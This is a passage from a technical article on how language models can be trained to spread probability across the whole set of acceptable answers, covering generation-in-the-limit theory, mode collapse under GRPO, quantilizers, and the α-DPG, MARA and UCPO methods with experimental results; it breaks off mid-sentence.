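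In general, allowing two or more attempts instead of one reduces the worst-case number of demonstrations from the order of 1/ε² to 1/ε. With k attempts, the part of this number that depends on how many candidate rules there are also shrinks by a factor of log k, so it is a quarter as large with 16 attempts as with two. This second reduction can disappear if one model has to match the demonstrator under every candidate rule at once. Both results assume that somebody can pick out the best response afterwards, which is easier for a program with tests than for a poem.

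### Generating without identifying the set

Covering the acceptable set is a separate problem from producing one member of it. The main theoretical model comes from *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024), where a "language" is any infinite set of strings and so can represent the acceptable responses to one open-ended prompt.

An adversary secretly chooses a target language K from a possibly infinite list of candidates. It then reveals the strings of K one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal each of them. The algorithm can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate, but it can't query whether a string belongs to K. After each example, it outputs a string. The algorithm generates in the limit if, after some finite time, every output is a string in K that has not yet been revealed.

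In an older version of this game, the algorithm has to identify K. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that this is impossible for many simple families of languages, and Dana Angluin later worked out exactly when it is possible. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every list of candidate languages, even against the worst adversary.

Two candidate languages show why generation is easier. One contains all strings, and the other contains only strings of even length. If every example so far has even length, the target language K could be either. A new string of even length is valid in both cases, so the algorithm can generate correctly without knowing which one K is. However, it avoids all strings of odd length until it sees one, even though they are valid if K contains all strings.

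The general algorithm works similarly. It lists candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and moves towards the smaller ones. At some point its candidate lies entirely inside K, and all its outputs from then on are valid. But the algorithm never detects when this has happened, so it keeps choosing smaller candidates, and its outputs may come from a tiny part of K.

### How much of the set an algorithm can cover

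Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether an algorithm has to give up breadth to guarantee validity. The answer depends on what counts as breadth.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) defines consistency and breadth strictly. Its examples are random draws from a distribution that gives every string in K a positive probability. A generator is consistent if, as the number of examples grows, the probability that it can output a training example or a string outside K goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen string in K goes to one.

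Suppose a generator sees examples from an unknown target language K, which belongs to a known list of candidates. If the list is not identifiable in Gold's sense, meaning that no algorithm can always settle on the right candidate from examples, then no generator can both output only strings in K and cover all of K. The proof applies to any generator for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output, including systems that write one token at a time. An algorithm could use a generator with both properties to identify K, which is impossible for these lists. The result still holds if the generator may miss a finite number of strings, as long as its output distribution must eventually stop changing.

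Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, ask for less. They list the strings of K in a fixed order and measure what share of the first n strings the algorithm ever outputs. The lower density is the limiting value of this share along its worst stretches:

lower density = lim inf, as n → ∞, of (outputs among the first n strings of K) / n.

If K is the even numbers in increasing order, an algorithm that outputs all the multiples of 4 has a density of 1/2. One that outputs only the powers of 2 has a density of zero, although it never runs out of new answers. The original algorithm can have zero density, but Kleinberg and Wei found one that generates in the limit and always has a density of at least 1/8. No algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2, because the adversary can reveal half of the strings first.

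*Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that later work reached this ceiling of 1/2 for every list of candidates. It also shows that there can be large gaps even when the average is good, because for some lists, every algorithm that is eventually always valid must leave arbitrarily long stretches of K nearly empty. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) points out that the choice of order also matters, since it determines which strings count as early and important.

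A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only finitely many rules, and every finite list of rules is identifiable, so the impossibility result does not apply to any particular chatbot. However, there is no limit on how many examples identification may take. With the two languages above, an adversary can show any number of even-length strings before the first odd-length one.

The definitions also concern which outputs are possible, whereas users care how often they occur. An ordinary language model gives every string a nonzero probability, unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. By the strict definition, it therefore always has breadth and is never consistent, whether its acceptance mass is 0.90 or 0.9999. Similarly, density counts everything an algorithm outputs over an endless run, so a high density doesn't mean that ten users who send the same prompt will get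 different answers.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that consistency and breadth are compatible for every list of candidates if the learner also sees strings labelled as outside K. This is probably the most useful result for a developer. In the office example, too, one check was more informative than any number of demonstrations. A developer who wants a broad set should therefore collect rejected responses as well as good ones, especially near the expected boundary. These results assume that the labels are always right, but the rubric judges and reward models that usually supply them make mistakes.

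### Generation errors and classification errors

A finite model can also make errors because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) gives an inequality that relates how well a model generates answers to how well it can tell good ones from bad.

Imagine a test in which half of the items are acceptable responses drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are drawn evenly from a finite set E of errors. A simple classifier accepts a response if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Let c be this classifier's error rate on the test. Then the language model's own error rate, 1 − Z, satisfies

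1 − Z ≥ 2c − |A|/|E| − g,

where A is the acceptable set. The gap g is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the responses the classifier accepts and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

The proof finds how much of the model's output must be errors, given each of the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts a fraction a of the errors, each of those has a model probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a fraction a of the model's output. If it rejects acceptable responses that make up a fraction b of the training distribution, the model must give rejected responses a total probability of at least b − g. Each rejected response has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so acceptable ones account for at most |A|/|E| of this total, and the rest falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality, because c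 is the average of a and b.

If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, errors outnumber acceptable responses by 100 to 1 and g is zero, then at least 19% of the model's output is wrong. The bound is uninformative for the toast example, which has four good responses and only one bad one. It is also weak for creative requests with very large acceptable sets, and strongest for questions of fact, where wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

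A model can avoid the errors this bound implies by giving less varied answers. If one answer makes up two-thirds of the training responses, a model that always returns it has a gap of 1/3 and may never make an error. The bound therefore implies errors for a model that imitates the training distribution when its own probabilities don't separate good answers from bad ones. A more accurate check can reduce these errors. If an outside check, such as running a program's tests, filters the model's drafts, the errors disappear and the good answers keep their relative probabilities.

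## How to distribute probability inside the set

Filtering a model's drafts keeps the acceptable ones in their original proportions, but an acceptable set doesn't require those proportions, and a developer might instead want every acceptable toast to be equally likely. A pass/fail reward doesn't favor either distribution, because every distribution inside A(x) earns the same average reward. Lochab and colleagues point out that once a model gives only acceptable answers, the reward provides no signal to move it from one distribution to another. The model's final distribution therefore depends on the path it took during training.

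### How training narrows the distribution

Lochab and colleagues explain the usual route using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples K responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the response's advantage, determines how much the update raises or lowers that response's probability.

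Suppose GRPO draws eight toasts and gets y1 five times, y2 twice and the wedding toast once. Each passing toast then has an advantage of about 0.38, and the wedding toast has one of −2.65. Although y1 and y2 are equally acceptable, five samples push up the probability of y1 and only two push up that of y2. y3 and y4 were not drawn, so they lose a little probability as y1 gains.

Answers that are already common therefore tend to gain the most. For two acceptable answers a and b, Lochab and colleagues derive

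expected change in log[π(a)/π(b)] = η · A⁺ · K · (π(a) − π(b)),

where η is the learning rate and A⁺ is the advantage of a passing response. If a starts ahead, the gap grows, and a larger gap speeds up the next change. Rare answers eventually drop out of the samples. At a probability of 0.02, the travel wish y4 is missing from 85% of groups of eight, and the less often it appears, the fewer chances training has to reinforce it.

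Lochab and colleagues tested this on a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and tracked every probability over 300 updates. When the probabilities of the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the initially most likely one ended with most of their combined probability in all five runs. Entropy among the three, which measures how evenly they share probability, ended at about 16% of its maximum. That is roughly its value when one output has 96% and the other two share the rest. With a more even starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1, the same output ended with the most probability, and the final entropy was 32% of its maximum.

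Even when the three correct outputs started out equally likely, every run collapsed onto one of them. Three runs collapsed onto the same output, and one run collapsed onto each of the other two. Chance differences between the early samples apparently determined which output each run collapsed onto.

Collapse doesn't depend on sampling luck, however. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward, with no sampling noise. For two acceptable answers with a pass/fail reward, their equation becomes

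rate of change of log[π(a)/π(b)] = (1 − Z) · (π(a) − π(b)).

If the toast model follows this equation, y1 rises from 60% to more than 80% while the wedding toast falls from 10% to 1%. When the wedding toast reaches 0.1%, y1 is at about 93%, y2 has dropped from 20% to 5%, and y4 has dropped from 2% to 0.3%. All four good toasts have the same reward throughout. Because of the factor 1 − Z, the pressure toward collapse weakens as failures become rare, so full collapse would take a very long time.

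Both analyses assume that training can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a language model, all responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that raises y1's probability probably also raises that of y3, which rewords the same joke. With a KL penalty, the objective has a single best solution, which keeps equally rewarded answers in the reference model's proportions. Training may still fail to reach that solution, but Sinha and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that collapse is inevitable with or without the penalty.

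### Four rules compared

The table shows four sampling rules applied to the toast prompt. The first is the target of training on the original scores with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. The other three use only the boundary.

| Sampling rule | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded reward, β = 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.63 |
| Filtered reference distribution | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
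| Uniform over responses | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Uniform over meaning classes | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The first row uses the exponential formula for training with a KL penalty. At this β, a score lead of 0.02 multiplies a response's relative probability by e², or about 7.4, which is enough for y2 to overtake y1, even though y1 started out three times as likely. In the last row, y1 and y3 split the one-third probability assigned to the alarm-clock joke in proportion to their reference probabilities.

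No choice of β makes the graded rule even. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two responses are equally likely under the target when

R(b) − R(a) = β · (log π_ref(a) − log π_ref(b)).

For y1 and y2 this happens at β ≈ 0.018. For y1 and y4 it happens at β ≈ 0.003, where y2 is already much more probable than both. y4 is less probable than y2 at every β, because y2 has both the higher score and the higher reference probability.

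Sinha and colleagues propose another rule, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. With a pass/fail reward, this is the uniform rule over outcomes. But if a developer applies it to the raw toast scores and treats each toast as a separate outcome, the wedding toast still gets 0.30/3.51, or 8.5%, so the rule needs a boundary to exclude bad answers.

### Why filtering stays closest to the reference model

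Write f for the filtered reference distribution and q for any distribution inside the acceptable set. For acceptable responses, π_ref(y) = Z · f(y), so

KL(q ‖ π_ref) = Σ q(y) · log[q(y) / (Z · f(y))] = KL(q ‖ f) − log Z.

The term −log Z is the same for every q, and KL(q ‖ f) is zero when q equals f and positive otherwise. So f is the only fully acceptable distribution at the minimum distance from the reference model. For the toasts, that distance is −log 0.9, or about 0.11.

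Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue on this basis that f preserves all the original model's diversity. It keeps every acceptable answer the model could already give, but it also keeps their relative probabilities, so two-thirds of the toasts are still the same alarm-clock joke.

A developer can follow this rule without training by sampling drafts until one passes. The probability that n drafts fail and the next one is an acceptable response y is (1 − Z)ⁿ · π_ref(y). Summing over all n gives π_ref(y)/Z, which is f(y). The procedure takes 1/Z drafts on average, which is 1.11 for the toasts but 100 for a prompt where one draft in 100 passes.

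Training can also approximate f. With a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty, the best solution multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this solution approaches f as β goes to zero, and that a total acceptable share of μ requires

β = 1 / [log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − Z)/Z)].

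For 99% of responses to be acceptable, β must be about 0.42 for the toast prompt, where Z is 0.90, but about 0.11 for a prompt where Z is 0.01. Dymetman therefore considers μ a more meaningful setting than β. A developer who sets μ has to estimate Z, which only requires sampling a batch of responses from the reference model and running the pass/fail check on them.

### A limit on unexpected costs

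An acceptable response can have drawbacks that the boundary doesn't reflect. Suppose the travel wish y4 would upset a colleague who is retiring because of ill health. The reference model produces this toast 2% of the time, and the filtered reference distribution produces it 2.2% of the time. The uniform rule raises this to 25%, and giving each meaning class equal probability raises it to 33%.

The filtered distribution limits every cost of this kind. For any cost c(y) that is never negative,

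average cost under f = Σ π_ref(y) · c(y) / Z, summed over y in A(x), ≤ (average cost under π_ref) / Z.

Filtering the toasts can therefore raise any unmeasured harm by at most 11%. No other distribution inside the set guarantees as low a limit. If a rule makes each acceptable response at most k times as likely as before, summing over the set gives 1 ≤ k · Z, so k is at least 1/Z, and only filtering reaches that minimum. The uniform rule makes y4 12.5 times as likely, and the graded rule makes y2 about 3.4 times as likely.

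Jessica Taylor used this bound to design a safer AI agent, the quantilizer, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people would take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an agent that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of the ordinary distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy that respects such a limit.

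Quantilizers are meant to address the risk that a maximizer may find a strange action that scores well but does great harm. MIRI gives the example of a system that reduces cancer rates by increasing the rate of another terminal illness. A plain satisficer could do the same, since the action meets its standard. A quantilizer is unlikely to do so if such actions are very rare in the ordinary distribution.

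For the toast prompt, a quantilizer that uses the top 90% matches the filtered reference distribution, because y1 to y4 make up the best-scoring 90% of the reference model's output. One that uses the top 10% always returns y2, so a quantilizer with a small fraction can be as narrow as a maximizer. A quantilizer fixes the limit on harm and lets the lowest accepted score vary, while a fixed boundary does the reverse. If only one draft in 100 passes a fixed boundary, filtering could multiply an unmeasured harm by 100.

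If the reference model often gives harmful responses, a limit of 1.11 times that rate still allows many of them. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When a cost depends on a whole series of responses, the limits can multiply. Over 50 filtered responses with Z = 0.90, the limit is (1/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 194 times the cost under the reference model. For costs that add up from one response to the next, it stays at 1.11 times.

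### The case for equal probabilities

The filtered reference distribution puts most of its probability on y1, the alarm-clock joke. If that joke is unusable, for example because the colleague worked nights, only 33% of the model's output is still usable, not counting the loss of y3, which has the same problem. Under the uniform rule, 75% is still usable if any one response fails.

Lochab and colleagues prove the general case. If an adversary removes up to s of the m acceptable responses, always picking the most probable ones, the uniform rule keeps the largest possible share of the output, 1 − s/m.

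This argument is strong only if popular answers are the most likely to fail. If one of the four toasts becomes unusable, and each is equally likely to be that one, every rule inside the set keeps an average of 75% of its probability on usable toasts. The uniform rule then removes the risk of a large loss but doesn't improve the average. Popular answers may fail more often, for instance because an audience has heard the joke before.

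Lochab and colleagues also offer an argument from entropy. They add an entropy bonus of strength τ to the pass/fail reward and claim that the uniform rule over acceptable responses is the exact and only solution for any small enough τ. This isn't quite right. An entropy bonus works like a KL penalty with a uniform reference model, so the formula for the best solution becomes

π(y) ∝ exp(R(y)/τ).

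Each acceptable response has weight e^(1/τ), and each unacceptable one has weight 1. The acceptable responses are equally likely, as claimed, but the unacceptable ones have nonzero probability at every τ above zero.

The proof wrongly assumes that moving a small probability ε changes the entropy by at most a fixed multiple of ε. Giving ε to a response that had zero probability adds about ε · log(1/ε) to the entropy, which is larger than any fixed multiple of ε once ε is small enough. For small enough ε, the gain in entropy therefore outweighs the lost reward.

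The error hardly matters for the toasts, because the wedding toast appears only about once in 88,000 replies at τ = 0.1. In the toy model with 17 wrong outputs, the wrong outputs get 3.7% of the probability at τ = 0.2. There are far more possible wrong outputs in text. If unacceptable responses outnumber acceptable ones by 10¹⁰⁰ to one, τ has to be below about 0.0043 for 99% of the output to be acceptable.

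Lochab and colleagues found in a toy experiment that a larger entropy bonus shifted more probability to wrong outputs. Their proposed training method avoids this by encouraging an even spread of probability only among correct responses.

### What should count as one answer

Giving every acceptable string equal probability favors content that can be worded in more ways. Suppose each word of a toast has one acceptable synonym. A five-word toast then has 32 versions, and a 20-word toast has about a million. A uniform distribution would produce some version of the longer toast 32,768 times as often, even though the versions of each toast differ only in wording. If the boundary sets no limit on length, the acceptable set may be infinite, and no distribution can give infinitely many strings the same positive probability.

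Even in the small example, the alarm-clock joke gets half of the probability because the model has two wordings for it. Giving each meaning class equal probability solves this. Adding another wording of the joke would then divide the joke's one-third share more finely, but would not reduce the probability of the thanks or the travel wish.

The developer then needs a second rule for choosing a wording within a class. Using the reference proportions, as in the table, keeps the model's usual preference between y1 and y3. Splitting the class's probability evenly among its wordings would bring back the problem of counting trivial variants, although only within that class.

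The result also depends heavily on the class boundaries. If a classifier groups thanks and travel wishes together as "warm wishes", the joke's probability rises from a third to a half. If it separates the two wordings of the joke, the rule again gives each string 0.25. Sameness of meaning also may not be transitive, as with Luce's cups of coffee. A chain of small rewordings can turn one joke into a different joke, with no obvious place to divide them.

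Lochab and colleagues analyze collapse over groups of texts that share a reasoning strategy, but their training method gives extra weight to individual texts with low probability. A correct text can have low probability because its strategy is unusual, but also because it is long or awkwardly worded. Sinha and colleagues count outcomes, which is closer to a uniform rule over classes, provided that someone can identify which responses lead to the same outcome.

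### Three explanations of collapse

Researchers disagree about why trained models become narrow. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute this to the target, which is already narrow when scores are graded and β is small, so better training would only bring the model closer to that narrow target. Under a pass/fail reward, lowering β doesn't make rare acceptable answers more likely relative to common ones, so y1 remains 30 times as likely as y4.

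Kruszewski and colleagues think the target can be fine and blame the way training measures the model's distance from it. KL divergence isn't symmetric. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ f), averages over samples from the model, while forward KL, KL(f ‖ π), averages over samples from the target. Two simple models show the difference when the target is the filtered reference distribution.

| Model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
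|---|---|---|
| Always returns y1 | 0.41 | infinite |
| The reference model, unchanged | infinite | 0.11 |

The collapsed model is much closer to the target when measured by reverse KL, because it never makes an error, but the reference model is closer when measured by forward KL, because it can produce every good toast.

Reward training with a KL penalty amounts to reducing the reverse KL to a slightly softened target, in which bad answers keep a little probability. This softening makes the divergence finite, but with a small β the objective still penalizes bad answers far more than missing good ones. For example, when β is below about 0.044, a model that always returns y1 scores higher than one that follows the filtered reference distribution 98% of the time and congratulates the colleague on a wedding the other 2%.

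GX-Chen and colleagues object that the usual contrast between the two divergences applies only when a model can't represent the target. Once β is small enough, the filtered reference distribution scores better than both of the models just compared, so a flexible model with perfect training would reach nearly the same distribution with either divergence. The dispute is partly about whether language models are flexible enough to represent the target. Dymetman cites proofs that no standard model that writes one token at a time can represent certain filtered distributions, even when the filter is simple.

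In his toy experiment, the outputs are sequences of three digits from 0 to 2, and a sequence passes if its first and last digits match. The model chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first digit when it chooses the third. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by repeating the previous digit. The filtered target gives about 49% to the other six passing sequences. With β = 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone.

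The model of this kind with the lowest forward KL covers the target much better, but only about 39% of its outputs pass, compared with 35% before training. If the model can't represent the target, the developer has to give up either accuracy or breadth.

Dymetman also tried a model that could represent the target exactly. With a small β, training with exact gradients still collapsed, so the model's limits can't fully explain the collapse. The path of training also matters.

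The third explanation, from Lochab and colleagues, combines the feedback loop in training with the fact that a pass/fail reward scores all passing outputs equally. Their analysis omits the KL penalty. The second explanation approaches the same case as β shrinks. Kruszewski and colleagues note that at β = 0 only the average reward remains and nothing preserves diversity.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues helps separate these accounts. They trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer either 1 or 2 and gave both answers the same reward. With an ordinary KL penalty and a range of β values, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the answers. Most gave 1, which the model had favoured before training.

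With equal rewards, the best solution keeps the two answers in their original ratio. A skewed target therefore explains why 1 kept its advantage, but not why 2 disappeared, unless 2 was already extremely rare. The training dynamics that Lochab and colleagues describe fit the experiment better than GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation does.

The three accounts are compatible because they mostly apply to different cases. With graded scores and a small β, a skewed target is enough to produce collapse. With pass/fail rewards, a developer can compare the proportions of equally rewarded answers before and after training. If the proportions have changed a lot, the target isn't the cause, and the likely causes are the model's limits or the training process. If they haven't, the reference model's answers already lacked variety.

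### What breadth is for

Someone who asks for one toast sees only one, so they can't tell whether the model would have given the next person something else. Breadth may even make that person worse off. Suppose 60% of people want a joke, 30% want thanks and 10% want a travel wish, and the model has no information about who wants what. Always returning a joke pleases 60% on the first try. The filtered reference distribution pleases about 52%, and giving the three classes equal probability pleases 33%.

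The comparison changes if people can ask again until they get what they want. Someone who wants an answith probability p needs 1/p tries on average. If the classes are equally likely, everyone needs three tries on average. Under the filtered reference distribution, the average is 6.6, mostly because people who want a travel wish need 45. If the model only tells jokes, 40% of people never get what they want. The average is lowest, at 2.7 tries, when each class's probability is proportional to the square root of the share of people who want it. Making the classes equally likely comes close to this and doesn't require knowing what people want.

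Breadth also matters when many people use the same model and would rather not sound alike, because the value of one person's answer then depends on what the model gives the others. Two colleagues who each ask for a toast for the same party get the same kind of toast 62% of the time under the filtered reference distribution. Giving every string equal probability reduces this to 38%, and giving every class equal probability reduces it to 33%, the lowest rate possible with three classes.

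In mathematics and programming, the purpose of spreading probability across different acceptable answers is usually to solve harder problems. Kruszewski and colleagues distinguish precision, the chance that one attempt is correct, from coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. They work on formal proofs, where a checker can reject failed attempts and a hard theorem may need an unusual approach.

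Suppose one method proves 60% of a set of theorems, a second proves 50%, and together they prove 80%. A model that always uses the first method has a precision of 60% and never proves more than that, even with more attempts. A model that chooses between the methods at random has a precision of 55%, but with enough attempts it proves nearly 80%. The gain comes entirely from the 20% of theorems that only the second method can prove. When both methods can prove a theorem, finding a second valid proof doesn't increase coverage.

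## Training a model to sample broadly within the set

A developer who draws drafts until one passes samples exactly from the filtered reference distribution, but has to check every draft and spend compute on the rejected ones. Training can do much of this filtering in advance. Several recent methods keep the usual loop of sampling, scoring and updating, but change the reward or weight that each acceptable response receives.

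### α-DPG

Kruszewski and colleagues train a model toward the filtered reference distribution, f, using α-distributional policy gradient (α-DPG). The method requires a reference model, a set of prompts and a checker that marks each response as passing or failing. For each prompt, training repeats these steps.

1. The current model π generates a few responses, and the checker marks them.
2. The same responses provide an estimate of Z_ref, the reference model's acceptance mass. The estimate is the average of π_ref(y)/π(y), with failing responses counted as zero.
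3. Each response gets the reward

 min[ (f(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, M ],

 where f(y) is π_ref(y)/Z_ref for a passing response and 0 for a failing one, and M is a cap, set at 10 in the experiments.
4. The update raises or lowers the response's probability according to how its reward compares with the average of the other rewards for that prompt.

The ratio f(y)/π(y) is large when the model gives an acceptable response less often than the target does. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls how much this ratio matters. Suppose training has drifted until the model gives the alarm-clock joke y1 a probability of 0.90 and the travel wish y4 a probability of 0.002. The target gives them 0.667 and 0.022.

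| α | Reward for y1 | Reward for y4 | Reward for the wedding toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.26 | 10 (capped) | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 | 2.3 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.0003 | 0.002 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, the reward is almost the same for every passing toast, so training behaves much like ordinary pass/fail training. At α = 0, one sample of y4 can dominate an update. Kruszewski and colleagues report that without the cap, training is unstable when α is about 0.5 or lower.

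Each value of α corresponds to a way of measuring the distance between the model and its target. It approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that the distance splits into two parts:

D_α(π, f) = (1 − Z_π^α) / [α(1 − α)] + Z_π^α · D_α(q, f),

where Z_π is the trained model's acceptance mass and q is its distribution among acceptable responses. The first part charges the model for bad responses, and the second charges it for spreading its good responses differently from the target. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit for any model that ever fails, so it swamps the second.

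For the toasts, we can use the formula to compare the unchanged reference model, which fails 10% of the time but has the right proportions, with a model that always returns y1. The two are equally far from the target when 0.9^α = 0.667^(1−α), or α ≈ 0.79. The reference model is closer below that value, and the model that always returns y1 is closer above it.

Supervised training on filtered samples is a special case of α = 0. A developer draws a fixed batch of responses from the reference model, discards the failures and trains on the rest by maximum likelihood. The α = 0 update averages over samples from the current model and weights each by f(y)/π(y). That equals an average over samples from the reference model, with a weight of 1/Z_ref for each passing response and zero for each failing one. A developer who samples 1,000 toasts would expect to keep 600 copies of y1, 200 of y2, 80 of y3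 and 20 of y4, in line with the filtered proportions.

The model can overfit a fixed batch, and on a prompt where one draft in 100 passes, the developer throws away 99% of the samples. α-DPG keeps drawing from the current model, which passes more often as it improves. Kruszewski and colleagues did not compare α-DPG with supervised training on filtered samples, so their experiment doesn't measure how much drawing new samples helps.

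### The test on Lean proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Kruszewski and colleagues held out 200 of 10,000 Lean problems for testing and trained a theorem-proving model with seven billion parameters on the rest. After 200 training steps, they drew 256 proofs for each test problem. Pass@1 is the share of these proofs that Lean accepted, averaged over problems, and pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one accepted proof.

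| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| GRPO that rewards pass@k directly | 55.9 | 87.5 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8 | 86.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
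| α-DPG, α = 0.96 | 69.6 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

Plain GRPO made single attempts much more reliable, but the trained model solved 11 fewer problems in total than the starting model. The starting model caught up at about 16 attempts per problem. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. With α = 0.25, pass@1 rose less, but the model solved 15 more problems than the GRPO model did.

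The test had only 200 problems, so half a percentage point is one problem and small differences are unreliable. On pass@256, the model trained with α = 0.25 solved four more problems than the starting model and two more than the best rival. The apparently excellent compromise at α = 0.96 is probably noise, because pass@256 was 84.5% at α = 0.95 and 81.5% at α = 0.97, and a real effect of α is unlikely to vary so erratically between such close settings. The results show the overall trade-off between precision and coverage much more clearly than they show which α is best.

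A strong KL penalty also did nearly as well as α = 0.25, scoring 1.3 points lower on pass@1 and solving three fewer problems. A developer who already trains with GRPO might reasonably try the penalty first.

None of these models came close to the filtered reference distribution. A model that matched it exactly would succeed on every attempt at any problem the starting model can solve, so its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%. At α = 0.25, 38% of proofs still failed. The experiment therefore compares the directions in which 200 steps of training moved the model, and doesn't show where each method would end up with further training.

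GRPO and α = 0.999 made many problems of medium difficulty easy, but some hard problems became unsolvable within 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, only three problems became unsolvable. The entropy of the lemmas used in the proofs, a measure of their variety, was 4.14 for the starting model, 3.87 for α = 0.25 and 2.60 for GRPO. These figures include failed proofs, so part of GRPO's decline may be the loss of bad ideas. That loss can't explain GRPO's lower pass@256, which counts only successes.

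### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues want every response above a cutoff to be equally likely. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), leaves the training algorithm and its KL penalty alone and rewrites the rewards. In each batch, it takes as its anchor, z, the passing response with the highest reference probability. A response below the cutoff keeps its score. A passing response y gets

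R(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

With β = 0.01, a cutoff of 0.75 and y1 as the anchor, the toasts get these rewards.

| Response | Original score | MARA reward | Target probability, original score | Target probability, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 (anchor) | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.82 | 0.811 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| y3 | 0.78 | 0.820 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| y4 | 0.81 | 0.834 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
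| y5 (wedding) | 0.30 | 0.300 | near 0 | near 0 |

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by e^(R/β). The bonus adds a factor of π_ref(z)/π_ref(y), which is 3 for y2 and 30 for y4, exactly canceling the difference in reference probability. Once a toast has passed, its original score no longer matters, so y2 loses its lead. No reward changes by more than 0.04.

This is the uniform rule over responses, and it may work poorly for long texts. At β = 0.01, a passing response that is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than the anchor gets a bonus of 1.0, which exceeds the range of the toast scores. A story could be that much less likely because it is a hundred words longer, in which case MARA would reward the extra length as if it were rare content.

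In the experiment where a model had to answer 1 or 2, ordinary training nearly always produced a model that gave only one of the two answers. With MARA, many runs produced models that gave both answers almost equally often and still used the required format. The task suits MARA well because it has only two short answers, which can be checked exactly.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried open-ended chat, which is closer to the requests that motivate acceptable sets. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on prompts from real conversations and scored its responses with a reward model. Since nobody could say what score counted as good, they set the cutoff at an upper quantile of the scores in each batch, so it rises as the model improves. They tested two versions, which apply the KL penalty in opposite directions, and compared them with GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO.

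| Model | Training reward | Score from a second reward model | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

Distinct answers are counted by meaning class. MARA improved both this count and the score from the second reward model, which was not used in training. This is encouraging because methods that increase variety often produce worse answers. But the reverse-KL version is ahead of RLOO by only 0.26 classes, about one standard error. The ordinary methods also lost almost no classes, so the experiment had very little collapse to prevent. The average distance between embeddings fell under every method, including MARA.

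The last test used chemical language models, which write molecules as strings of text. The reward combined how strongly a molecule was predicted to bind to its target with how easily chemists could make it. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established method, and counted the unique molecules that scored above a threshold within a fixed number of reward calculations. On the first task, the count rose from 6,569 to 6,834 at a threshold of 0.80 and from 1,614 to 1,796 at 0.85. On the second, it rose from 5,433 to 5,635 and from 1,098 to 1,235 at the same thresholds. With five runs per method, only the increases at 0.80 on the first task and at 0.85 on the second were statistically significant.

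Although the number of molecules rose, the count of structurally dissimilar ones fell from 67 to 59 in the first comparison and barely changed in the other three.

### UCPO

MARA compares each response with the reference model. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), which Lochab and colleagues developed for mathematics, aims for equal probabilities among correct responses without one. For each prompt, it maximizes

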